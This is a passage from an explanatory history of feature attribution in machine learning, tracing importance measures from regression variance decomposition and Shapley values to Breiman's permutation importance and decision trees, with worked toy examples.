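# The history of feature attribution in machine learning

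## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, measuring how much that input mattered. The numbers can describe the model as a whole (income counts for more than age across a lender's decisions) or one of its outputs (a missed payment lowered this applicant's score the most). Both kinds are in daily use. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 81% of firms already using AI used some method of explaining their models. The most common methods were feature importance (72%) and Shapley additive explanations (SHAP, 64%). SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

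### Features, models and errors

Attribution methods belong to supervised learning, in which a computer derives a general rule from examples with known answers. Each example pairs a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₚ), with a target y. For a lender, the features might be a borrower's income, age and number of open accounts, and the target might be whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches a family of functions for one whose outputs are close to the targets. That function, f, is the model, and f(x) is its prediction for the case x. A loss function, such as the squared difference between y and f(x), measures how far each prediction is from its target, and the average loss is the model's error. *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022) explains that analysts measure this error on cases they kept out of training, because the error on the training cases tends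 to make the model look more accurate than it is.

Machine learning researchers use "feature" for what statisticians call a "predictor", "covariate" or "variable". *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses "variable" for a raw input and "feature" for something computed from raw inputs, except where the difference does not affect the algorithm, when it uses the words interchangeably. This report uses "feature" for both raw and computed inputs.

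A linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of its features, so a reader can take each weight as the effect of its feature. A neural network or a vote among several hundred decision trees has no such weight for each feature. Attribution methods compute a number for each feature after training, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

### Four questions with one name

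People usually say these numbers measure a feature's "importance," which can mean at least four things: that the feature is worth keeping, that a model relies on it, that it drove a particular prediction, or that it matters in the world.

Feature selection is the choice of which features to keep. Guyon and Elisseeff, writing about fields such as gene expression analysis, where there are tens or hundreds of thousands of variables, gave it three aims: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. These aims can conflict. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which y equals x₁ exactly and x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise. If x₁ is available, x₂ can be dropped without making predictions worse. But x₂ on its own predicts y almost perfectly, so a scientist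 would be wrong to infer from its removal that it had nothing to do with y.

A model's owner may want to know which features it relies on. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer to call this "model reliance" because other writers also use "importance" for claims about the data. Their measure builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's permutation importance, the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. They divide the error after shuffling by the ordinary error, so a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. The ratio describes only one model, and two models can predict equally well while relying on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore also compute the highest and lowest reliance among all the nearly best models of a given class.

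An applicant whom the bank has turned down wants to know which features drove that prediction, and neither answer is much help. Past bankruptcies are rare, so shuffling that column may barely change the model's total error, even though a bankruptcy may fully account for one applicant's refusal.

A model can rely on a feature that does not cause the outcome it predicts. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a forecaster who has no record of today's weather, only a feature called "wet ground". Wet ground helps to predict tomorrow's weather, so a good model will rely on it, even though wetting the ground does not cause rain.

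The answers can differ widely even in tiny examples. Ewald and colleagues let x₁ and y be independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, make x₂ an exact copy of x₁, and take the model f = x₁ − x₂. The model predicts 0 on every real case, so its average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ stops the two copies from cancelling and raises the error to 3. The model therefore relies heavily on a feature that carries no information about the target. Their more ordinary example is a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features and explains 90% of the variation on test data. Shuffling each feature and retraining without it both put temperature, season, humidity and the passage of time among the top six, but in different orders.

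Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish kinds of feature importance by defining what it means for a feature not to matter. The feature may have no statistical association with the target, add nothing to the best achievable prediction, leave the function f unchanged, or have no causal effect. They treat these as separate questions and prove conditions under which two of them have the same answer. For instance, if an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, no association implies no causal effect, and vice versa. Without such a condition, one does not imply the other. Similarly, according to the description of *xplainfi* (2026), an R package for computing importance scores, scores derived from a model's loss depend on how the user changes the feature's values and are not general measures of statistical dependence.

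### Baselines and removal

Global importance is a number that describes a feature's role in the model, or in the data, as a whole. Local attribution is a number that describes a feature's part in one prediction. It usually has a sign, since a feature can push a score up or down.

A local attribution also needs a baseline to compare the prediction with. The baseline may be the prediction for a neutral input, such as an all-black image, or the average prediction over many cases. Changing the baseline changes the quantity attributed to the features.

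Starting from the baseline, most methods score each feature by simulating its absence. A trained model normally needs a value for every feature, so the analyst must choose a rule for removing one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found that 26 methods that had looked unrelated all work by removing features. Some methods substitute a neutral value, some average the prediction over other values the feature could have had, and some train a new model without the feature. The paper defines each method by its removal rule, the model behaviour it tracks (such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how it summarises the results as one number per feature.

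Averaging over other values can create unrealistic inputs when features are related. For example, a loan file may contain both the amount borrowed and the monthly repayment. Marginal removal draws replacement repayments from all applicants, regardless of the amount, so it can pair a huge loan with a tiny repayment. Conditional removal draws only repayments that fit the amount.

Which rule is better depends on the question. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, ran the same attribution method under both rules on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model of loan default on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the features one after another to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal removal. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a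 linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average. The second task was more informative. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and checked which ranking found more of the 40. Conditional removal found more, because it spreads credit over correlated genes, including some that the fitted model had ignored. Chen and colleagues conclude that a refused loan applicant needs attributions that are true to the model, while a biologist needs attributions that are true to the data.

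### A loan score with two features

A toy lender shows why the step from removal to one number per feature is hard. The lender records two facts about each applicant: a is 1 for a steady job and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 for a home owner and 0 otherwise. The score is

f = 10a + 20b + 30ab.

The last term is a bonus that only applicants with both a job and a home receive. The two features are independent and each value is equally likely, so a quarter of applicants fall in each row.

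| Steady job (a) | Owns a home (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 60 |

The mean score is 90/4 = 22.5. An applicant with a = b = 1 scores 60 and asks how much of that score is due to the job and how much to the home.

One way to answer is to remove each fact in turn. Without the job, the score drops from 60 to 20, a loss of 40. Without the home, it drops from 60 to 10, a loss of 50. The losses sum to 90, one and a half times the score. The other way is to start from an empty file, which scores 0, and add each fact on its own. The job adds 10 and the home adds 20, for a total of 30, half the score.

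The bonus causes both failures. Removing either fact loses all 30 points of the bonus, so the first sum counts it twice (60 + 30 = 90). Neither fact earns the bonus alone, so the second sum leaves it out (60 − 30 = 30). The formula doesn't determine how much of the bonus each fact should get. Both procedures are used in practice. Covert and colleagues list permutation importance, which removes features one at a time, and fitting a separate model to each feature, which includes them one at a time.

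A feature's importance can depend on whether it is measured by adding the feature or by removing it. Ewald and colleagues use an example with two fair coins, where y is 1 when exactly one lands heads. Either coin alone is useless for predicting y, but the two together predict it perfectly. Each coin therefore has zero importance when added on its own, yet removing either one from the pair makes the prediction no better than chance.

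The sums above depend on two choices. First, "without the job" meant setting a = 0, which records that the applicant has no steady job, rather than leaving a unknown. Averaging over both values of a would give different numbers. Second, the baseline was the empty file, which left 60 points to explain, whereas measuring from the mean score leaves only 37.5. Because a and b are independent, marginal and conditional removal agree for this lender, so any difficulty in the example comes from the bonus and not from correlation.

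### What "standard" means, and where the story starts

For this history, a method is standard when it appears in common software, textbooks, regulation and daily practice. In 2020, Molnar and colleagues listed general packages for interpreting models in both R and Python, noted that large technology companies offered such software, and said that the European Union's data protection regulation had spurred the debate about explanation. The British survey of 2024 provides evidence of daily practice.

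A method can still rank features wrongly when they are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, complain that users often overlook textbook warnings about this. They generated artificial data with 50 features, fitted four common types of model, and compared the feature rankings from four popular tools, including SHAP and permutation importance, with the coefficients used to generate the data. With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With mildly correlated features (a median correlation of about 0.20), the typical rank agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and in some of the 500 runs it was negative.

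That result is bad for anyone who reads the scores as facts about the world, but it is weaker evidence that the tools misdescribe the models. A fitted model may itself have shifted weight from one correlated feature to another, and a tool that reported this faithfully would do worse on the test. Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods together unless they are known to target the same notion of relevance. Users seem to get little help choosing a method. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners picked methods largely on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or agreement with what they already believed.

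The short histories of the field only partly explain how methods with such well-known weaknesses spread so far, and they start at different points. Molnar and colleagues begin with the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet in the early nineteenth century, then move on to the decision rules and trees of the mid-twentieth. They call the importance measure built into random forests a milestone, and date the field's real take-off to about 2015, based on publications and Google searches. In their account, attribution continues an old statistical practice of interpreting a model's parts.

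Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a chapter written for a course, opens with Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to perform. He contrasts this with Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that the teacher of a learning machine would know little about what went on inside it. He then covers Marvin Minsky's preference for symbolic programs, the statisticians and psychologists who took up the problem around 1985, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and made opaque models hard to avoid. In this account, the problem is that programmers no longer understand their programs, and attribution would be one of several remedies. The chapter ends just as it reaches methods for explaining trained models. Bau credits Breiman with decision trees but leaves out his importance measure.

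Neither history addresses why the repair took the form of one number per feature. This leaves open how these methods became standard and whether they had to take this form. Researchers have suggested opposite answers to the second question. In a shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), Covert and colleagues find it remarkable that so many people arrived at feature removal somewhat independently, and they speculate that human psychology makes it a natural way to explain a complicated decision. Leif Hancox-Li and I. Elizabeth Kumar claim that the methods are contingent, meaning that under other historical conditions, inquiry could have produced different methods and still succeeded.

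## Importance as a share of explained variation

Long before anyone explained a neural network, researchers who fitted regressions wanted to know which features mattered most. They usually measured a feature's importance as its share of the explained variation. For example, patients differ in how ill they are. A regression accounts for some of these differences, and the researcher divides that part among the features.

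In *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, Fokoué (2025) credits Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher with the core concepts of correlation and regression. The correlation r measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square, r², is the proportion of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

Around 1920 the American geneticist Sewall Wright applied these tools to causes, to find out how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coats came from heredity and how much from environment. He drew a diagram with an arrow from each supposed cause to its effect and gave each arrow a path coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which the effect changes when that cause alone changes by one standard deviation. If the causes are uncorrelated, the square of a path coefficient is that cause's share of the effect's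 variance. These shares depend on the diagram, which the researcher has to supply. In 1930 Dunlap and Cureton applied Wright's method to every possible causal path in a linear model, which gave perhaps the first importance measure that needed no particular diagram.

Most later work dropped the diagram and kept two quantities from ordinary regression. Harp (1967), in *Use of Marginal R2 and Partial r2 in a Multiple Regression Analysis*, defines both for agricultural economists. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression equation explains. The standardized coefficient, β, is a feature's ordinary coefficient multiplied by the feature's standard deviation and divided by the outcome's. This puts features measured in cents, kilograms and years on one scale.

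### Two correlated features

Suppose two features correlate 0.5 with each other, and 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome. Their standardized coefficients are

β₁ = (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.467

β₂ = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.267

and R² is 0.413. This figure has three parts:

R² = β₁² + β₂² + 2β₁β₂r₁₂ = 0.218 + 0.071 + 0.124

If the features were uncorrelated, the last part would be zero and each feature's share would be obvious. Here it is 0.124, and the regression provides no basis for crediting it to one feature or the other.

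Adding the features one at a time doesn't help, because each feature's share depends on the order. The first feature explains 0.36 of the variance if it enters the equation first, but adds only 0.163 if it enters after the second. The second feature explains 0.25 if it enters first and adds 0.053 if it enters last. The total is 0.413 in either order, but the first feature appears almost seven times as important as the second when it enters first, and less important than the second when it enters last.

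### Hoffman's clinicians

The psychologist Paul Hoffman encountered this problem while trying to describe how clinicians make judgments. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) proposed giving a clinician a set of patient files, each consisting of scores on the same measures, and fitting a regression to the clinician's judgments, whether or not they were correct. In today's terms, the clinician is the opaque model and the regression is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one. By "mental process" Hoffman meant only a function that predicts the judgments from the information in the files, and he did not claim that the regression equation matched what went on in the clinician's head.

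He thought standardized coefficients were poor measures of the weight a clinician gave to each score. They are not comparable between clinicians whose judgments the regression fits to different degrees, and they do not account for all of the predictable variance. He therefore multiplied each coefficient by the feature's correlation with the judgment and divided by R²:

relative weight of feature i = βᵢrᵢ / R²

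These weights always sum to 1. In the example above they are 0.68 and 0.32. Hoffman wanted what later writers call additivity, but for shares of variance rather than for a single prediction.

He also considered whether a feature could receive weight just because it correlates with another feature. In his example, a judge is given high-school ratings and the father's IQ but uses only the school ratings to rate intelligence. If the father's IQ is related to the judgments only through the school ratings, its coefficient is zero, and so is its relative weight. This result is right if the goal is to describe the judge, and it anticipates the position Chen and colleagues call "true to the model."

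*Man versus model of man*, an analysis that builds on Hoffman's work, reports that on one diagnostic task, equations modeling the clinicians were generally more valid than the clinicians themselves, even on new cases. The equations were therefore not copies of the clinicians, since copies would have made the same mistakes.

According to Harp, the economist Mordecai Ezekiel had already described Hoffman's product, before division by R², in the 1941 edition of his textbook under the name "separate determination". Awkwardly, a share can also be negative. Hoffman gave a case in which one feature correlates 0.4 with the judgment, another correlates 0 with it, and the two correlate 0.707 with each other. The second feature gets a share of zero. If its correlation with the judgment were 0.1 instead, its share before division by R² would be −0.037, even though adding it to the equation would raise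 R² from 0.160 to 0.227.

Harp found negative shares in real data when he used ten terms, all statistically significant, to explain the sales of 110 convenience foods. Three of the ten shares were negative. He noted that a negative share doesn't mean the variable adds less than nothing, but this is hard to explain in a table to non-statisticians, who were part of his intended audience. He preferred to report what each variable adds when it enters last, and to list the rest of the explained variation as "joint effects". In the two-feature example, the joint effects would be 0.197, nearly half of the explained variation.

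The psychologist Richard Darlington reviewed such measures in 1968. The German statistician Ulrike Grömping summarised his list in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007). The measures agree when the features are uncorrelated. For the example, they give the following numbers, with sums taken before rounding.

| Measure | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
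|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with the outcome | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.610 |
| Gain in R² on entering last ("usefulness") | 0.163 | 0.053 | 0.217 |
| Squared standardized coefficient | 0.218 | 0.071 | 0.289 |
| Coefficient times correlation (Hoffman) | 0.280 | 0.133 | 0.413 |

Only Hoffman's measure sums to R². In 1987, John Pratt published criteria that justify it, which persuaded some authors to reconsider it. Grömping still rejects it because it can produce negative shares, and she considers non-negative shares indispensable.

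### Averaging over orders

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed another solution in a 1980 textbook, which was to compute the increase in R² from adding each feature for every order in which the features can enter, and take the average. In the example, the first feature gets (0.360 + 0.163)/2 = 0.262 and the second gets (0.250 + 0.053)/2 = 0.152. These shares sum to R², apart from rounding, and they can't be negative, because adding a feature to a regression never lowers R².

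Grömping's algebra for two features shows how averaging differs from Hoffman's product. Both methods give each feature half of the mixed term, 0.124. Averaging also moves an amount from the larger contributor to the smaller one, and this amount grows with the square of their correlation. Here it is 0.018, the difference between 0.280 and 0.262.

The statistician William Kruskal made the idea known in 1987. He recommended using the features' order if a relevant one is known, and proposed averaging over orders otherwise. His main version differed slightly from the textbook's because he measured each feature's gain as a proportion of the variance still unexplained when it entered. In the example, the first feature's gain on entering last is 0.163/0.75 = 0.218. His averages for the two features are 0.289 and 0.167, which sum to more than R².

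The textbook's version is a Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing what a team earns. The rule pays each member the average of what that member adds over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Treat the features as the team and let R² be the earnings. Nobody earns 0, the first feature alone earns 0.36, the second alone earns 0.25, and together they earn 0.413. Shapley's rule then requires the same sums as above. For p features,

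share of feature j = average over all orders of [R²(features before j, plus j) − R²(features before j)]

There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten features, but many orders put the same features before j, so the analyst only has to fit the 1,024 possible subsets, which was still a lot of regressions for 1980. Grömping suspects that the method stayed outside mainstream statistics partly because it required so much computation and partly because its inventors had justified it in an ad hoc way.

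None of the early versions mentioned Shapley. Theil and Chung applied the averaging principle to information instead of variance in 1988. Chevan and Sutherland extended it to other kinds of regression in 1991, under the name "hierarchical partitioning". John Stufken, commenting on their article in 1992, pointed out that their method was equivalent to the Shapley value and suggested that game theory might be of further use. Few people seem to have noticed the remark. David Budescu's *Dominance Analysis* (1993) introduced a procedure that, as Grömping notes, assigns exactly the same contributions. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin reinvented the method again, starting from game theory, and in 2004 they and a colleague published work on the "key drivers" of customer satisfaction.

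Grömping wrote *relaimpo*, a free R package for the method. According to its page at BHT Berlin, she originally wanted only a reasonably fast version of averaging over orders, and the package grew as she compared averaging with other methods. *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* (Grömping, 2006) describes six measures and recommends two of them, averaging and a 2005 proposal by Barry Feldman. US patents may have covered Feldman's proposal, so she distributed the version of the package containing it only outside the United States until the patents lapsed. In the package's entry in the public R archive (Grömping, 2023), she still recommends averaging.

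### Variance in computer simulations

Engineers ask a similar question when f is a computer program that calculates, for instance, the lift of an aircraft wing or the spread of malaria. They don't have to estimate f from data, but it may be slow to run and too complicated to read. They describe the uncertainty in each input with a probability distribution and ask which inputs cause most of the variance in the output.

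*Sobol' Indices*, a 2016 lecture by the Stanford statistician Art Owen, traces the method behind these indices to a 1923 study of potatoes by Fisher and Mackenzie. The analysis of variance splits a table of yields into an overall mean, an effect for each fertiliser, an effect for each variety, and an interaction, which is what the separate effects don't explain. Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 and the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' in 1969 extended this split from tables to functions. In the early 1990s Sobol' turned it into measures of importance.

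The toy lender from the previous section shows how this works. Its score was f = 10a + 20b + 30ab, where a records a steady job and b a home, and the mean score was 22.5. Applicants with a job score 35 on average and those without score 10, so a moves the score 12.5 points above or below the mean. Home owners average 40 and the others 5, so b moves it by 17.5. The interaction moves it by 7.5. For an applicant with both, 22.5 + 12.5 + 17.5 + 7.5 = 60, as it should be. Squaring the three movements gives the variances:

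518.75 = 156.25 (a) + 306.25 (b) + 56.25 (interaction)

Sobol' defined two indices for each input. The first counts only the input's own effect, which is 156.25 for a and 306.25 for b. The second, the total index, also counts every interaction the input takes part in, which gives 212.5 for a and 362.5 for b. These totals add up to more than the whole variance because the interaction is counted twice, like the bonus in the previous section.

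To estimate the total index, the engineer runs the program twice, changing one input to a new random value between runs and keeping the others fixed. The index is half the average squared change in the output. This method is close to permutation importance, except that it compares the function's outputs with each other rather than with known answers.

Owen (2014) showed that the Shapley value of variance explained lies between the two indices. When the inputs are independent, it splits the variance from each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For the lender, a gets 156.25 + 28.125 = 184.375 and b gets 334.375, or 36% and 64% of the variance. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) link this to the regression literature by identifying the Shapley division of R² as the measure from the 1980 textbook, which they describe as difficult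 to obtain.

Owen and Prieur focused mainly on dependent inputs. The usual generalisation of the analysis of variance is unavailable even for normally distributed inputs with some correlation, and where it is available, it can give negative importance. The Shapley value avoids both problems. Song, Nelson and Staum had already found in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that Sobol's two indices, even together, could misrepresent an output's sensitivity to dependent or interacting inputs. Their method approximates the Shapley value by random sampling to reduce computation.

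Not everyone will accept how the Shapley value treats dependent inputs. In one of Owen and Prieur's examples, f = 10⁶x₁ + x₂, and x₁ is always a million times x₂. Almost all of the output comes through x₁, yet the two inputs get equal shares. Owen and Prieur think this is reasonable, because anyone who knows either input knows the output. An engineer who wants to know how f uses each input might disagree.

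A share of variance also depends on the population. If 99% of the lender's applicants owned a home, b's share would fall from 64% to about 3%, although the formula would be the same. As with rare bankruptcies, a small global share can hide a large effect on one applicant. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) link global and local importance by changing the quantity that Shapley's formula divides. Dividing a change in one prediction gives local attributions, and dividing the variance gives global importance.

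### Explanation or selection

Most of these authors wanted to explain something, but not always the same thing. Wright wanted to find causes, and Hoffman wanted to describe a judge. Harp wanted a meaningful way to present a finished regression. *Dominance Analysis* is for researchers who test and compare "theoretically motivated models", and the key words of Kruskal's article include causation. Grömping reports that clients often ask statisticians to divide R² among the features, frequently because the clients want to decide where to intervene.

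Selection was a more explicit goal in engineering. Sobol' treated a small total index as grounds for fixing an input at a constant value. In a river flood model with eight inputs from Owen's lecture, the yearly maximum flow has an index of 0.35 for the height of the overflow, while the length of the river stretch has an index of less than a millionth. An engineer can stop varying the length and concentrate on the flow. In regression, some researchers ranked features by the order in which an automatic selection procedure picked them. Grömping objects that this relies on a single order. In the two-feature example, such a procedure would pick the first feature first and credit it with 0.36, even though it adds only 0.163 when it comes second.

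The two aims lead to different answers about a feature whose coefficient is zero. For prediction, the feature is useless once the others are available, so its share should be zero. Averaging over orders still gives the feature a positive share if it is correlated with a useful one. Feldman considered this a fault, and his 2005 measure weights the orders so that the share is zero.

Grömping uses two causal diagrams to defend giving a positive share to a feature whose coefficient is zero. In one, X₁ affects the outcome only by changing X₂ and X₃, so its coefficient is zero when all three are in the regression, even though it influences the outcome. In the other, X₂ affects X₁, and X₁ affects nothing, so a share of zero seems right. Both diagrams produce the same form of regression, so an analyst can't tell from the regression which one is true. She regards evening out the shares of correlated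 features as a precaution against this uncertainty. The evened-out shares also have a statistical advantage. In her simulations with four features, Feldman's shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than the evened-out ones when the features were positively correlated.

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, make a later version of her argument for scientists who want to learn about the data. They complain that popular importance methods serve mainly to explain models or select features, yet scientists use them to draw inferences about the world. The regression literature had the opposite emphasis, at least in its stated aims. Researchers used a fitted model mostly to understand something else, which in Hoffman's case was a person.

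### Doubts about the whole exercise

Some statisticians thought the question itself was a mistake. In 1990, Andrew Ehrenberg published a one-page piece in *The American Statistician* called "The Unimportance of Relative Importance". Grömping lists him among those who had reservations about the benefit of such measures, along with Ronald Christensen and Stufken, who recognised the Shapley value in 1992. Even Kruskal, who recommended a measure, called relative importance an "ambiguous concept" and said that every way of making it precise had drawbacks.

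Other critics opposed reading importance from coefficients. McNeil (1990) did so in *The Case Against Interpreting Regression Weights*, largely because, according to his critic Clifford Lunneborg, the estimates vary so much from sample to sample. Lunneborg replied that refusing to interpret the coefficients gives up the strength of regression, and that uncertainty is part of what the analyst has to interpret. Brown, in *The Beta or Not the Beta, What Is the Research Question*, concluded that standardized coefficients can't establish how important variables are or how they rank, and recommended discussing the variables as a group.

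Robyn Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* described a case in which equally weighted features correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings of graduate students, while the admissions committee's own judgments correlated only 0.19. If equal weights can predict that well, good predictions are weak evidence that a model's particular weights are right.

Grömping concedes that a detailed investigation based on a theory of causes is far more useful than a simple assessment of relative importance. She also warns that an intervention may change the correlations among the features as well as the feature it targets, so the outcome's variance may not respond as the shares suggest. But she argues that when researchers have no agreed theory, features with large shares are natural candidates for anyone who wants to influence the outcome. This is a reasonable way to choose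 what to study next, but a poor basis for acting directly. In her own second diagram, X₁ gets a positive share even though changing it would not affect the outcome.

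## Importance as lost predictive accuracy

The measures in the previous section divide up what a regression explains, so they can be no better than the regression. Leo Breiman's permutation importance instead measures lost accuracy, so it works for any model that makes predictions, including models too complicated to interpret. Breiman developed it after 13 years as a consultant, working mostly on prediction problems.

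### From probability theory to ship radar

Breiman took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1954 and earned tenure at UCLA as a probability theorist. Cutler (2010), his former student and collaborator, writes in *Remembering Leo Breiman* that Breiman got tired of theory, resigned, and wrote a probability textbook. He then became a consultant, although he had no formal training in statistics. He did some of this work at Technology Service Corporation, a Californian firm where William Meisel ran a division doing environmental studies and unclassified defence work.

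In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) lists some of the jobs. He predicted the class of a ship from radar and the class of a submarine from sonar, worked on hand-sent Morse code, and looked for the causes of delay in criminal trials. He describes two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency in detail.

In the first project, the agency wanted to predict high ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, because morning warnings came too late to be much use. Breiman had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted large linear regressions to the first five years, dropped the weaker variables, added squares and products of the others, and pruned again. The equations gave too many false alarms when tested on the last two years, and he considered the project a failure.

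The second project was to detect chlorine, a common ingredient of toxic compounds. The agency had each compound's mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments the molecule breaks into, but too few chemists to interpret all the spectra. Standard statistical methods were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length. Breiman drew up 1,500 yes–no questions that could be asked of any spectrum, and an algorithm arranged them into a decision tree. He built the tree from 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 others. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

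According to Cutler, Breiman got the idea of a tree while working on ship radar. The echo from a ship has a varying number of peaks, and their positions depend on the angle of view, so there was no fixed list of features to put into a regression. Meisel and Breiman (1977), in *Topics in the Analysis and Optimization of Complex Systems*, explained the method to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research by comparing it to looking up a word in a dictionary. The first letter narrows the search to one of 26 groups, the second letter narrows it again, and so on. They complained that the usual methods gave a "one gulp answer", which forced the analyst to reduce the data to a few features beforehand and permanently lose information.

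Meisel and Breiman's radar data had a reading for every two feet of ships up to 500 feet long. Each question in the tree was whether the echo had a peak between two given points along the ship. At each branching point, or node, the program chose from about 5,000 possible questions the one that most reduced uncertainty about the ship's class. With enough branches, a tree can classify every training case correctly and still be useless on new ones, so they set some cases aside for testing. They found that the trees often misclassified new ships whose readings fell just on the wrong side of a dividing line. Adding noisy copies of the training profiles helped, but they considered this a makeshift remedy. Throughout, they judged success by the error rate.

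Many engineers were instrumentalists, who treat a theory as a tool for making predictions that need not describe how things really are. *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (Jones, 2018) traces this attitude through the Cold War. Jones reports that by the late 1960s, most researchers in pattern recognition cared little whether a neural network resembled a brain, as long as it classified well. Earlier that decade, engineers at Philco, a division of Ford, had worked for the US Army on recognising features in photographs. Other early programs read the numbers printed on cheques. Companies acquired similar problems as they accumulated customer records, beginning with airline reservations in the 1960s.

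There was also a Soviet branch, which included Vladimir Vapnik, who worked at the Institute for Control Science in the 1960s and 1970s. He later contrasted a realist approach, which tries to understand how the data arose, with an instrumentalist one, which only looks for the function that best accounts for them. In the 1990s he worked at Bell Labs with Isabelle Guyon, who later co-wrote the survey of feature selection from the first section. Jones's history helps explain why someone would define importance as lost accuracy. If a model is judged only by its accuracy, then accuracy is also the obvious measure of what each input contributes.

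### Two cultures

A few years before Breiman joined Berkeley's statistics department in 1980, he described decision trees to a friend there, who first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman's 2001 essay answered that question at length and drew replies from David Cox, Bradley Efron and Bruce Hoadley, among others.

He divides statisticians into two cultures. In data modelling, the analyst assumes that the data came from a process of a known form, such as

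y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ + random noise,

then estimates the coefficients and interprets them as facts about the process. In algorithmic modelling, the analyst treats the process as unknown, looks for any function f(x) that predicts y, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

Breiman's main objection to data modelling was that its conclusions are about the model, and may be wrong about the world if the model imitates it poorly. The usual checks provide little protection against this error. When he simulated data with seven features and a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

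Breiman also pointed out that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30 for a regression. Many of the resulting regressions will have errors within 1% of the lowest, and the features that appear to matter differ from one to the next. The problem extends beyond data models to trees and neural networks. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

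Breiman's remedy was to combine many models, which made predictions more accurate and less dependent on the particular sample, but also made the result very hard to interpret. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a single large tree built from data on delays in criminal cases. One branch separated off District N, where cases took longer, and as he left he heard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. A judge could not have interpreted the votes of 100 trees this way. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

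He conceded that the greatest advantage of data models was the simple picture they gave of how features relate to the outcome. A forest has no coefficients, so it needed another way to show those relationships. He thought an analyst could have both accuracy and understanding, and wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." In this respect he was less of an instrumentalist than Jones's history suggests, since he wanted to predict well partly to learn about the process behind the data.

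### Credit for splits

Breiman's first importance measure came from single trees. In 1984 he published *Classification and Regression Trees* with Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. The book and its program are both known as CART. The four were not the first to grow such trees. In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Olshen points to a 1963 paper by Morgan and Sonquist on "automatic interaction detectors" and suggests that Breiman was not always generous about earlier work.

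To grow a tree, the program needs a measure of how mixed the classes are at a node. The earlier report to the Air Force had used entropy. Breiman and Stone, in a report republished as *Machine Learning Classic* (2016), used a generalisation of the Gini index of diversity. If p₁, p₂, … are the proportions of the classes at a node, the index is

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The Gini index, G, is 0 when every case belongs to the same class. Suppose that 40 of 100 borrowers defaulted, so that G = 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Splitting them by missed payments gives one group of 50 with 35 defaults and another of 50 with 5. The two groups have indices of 0.42 and 0.18, which average 0.30, so the gain from the split is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18.

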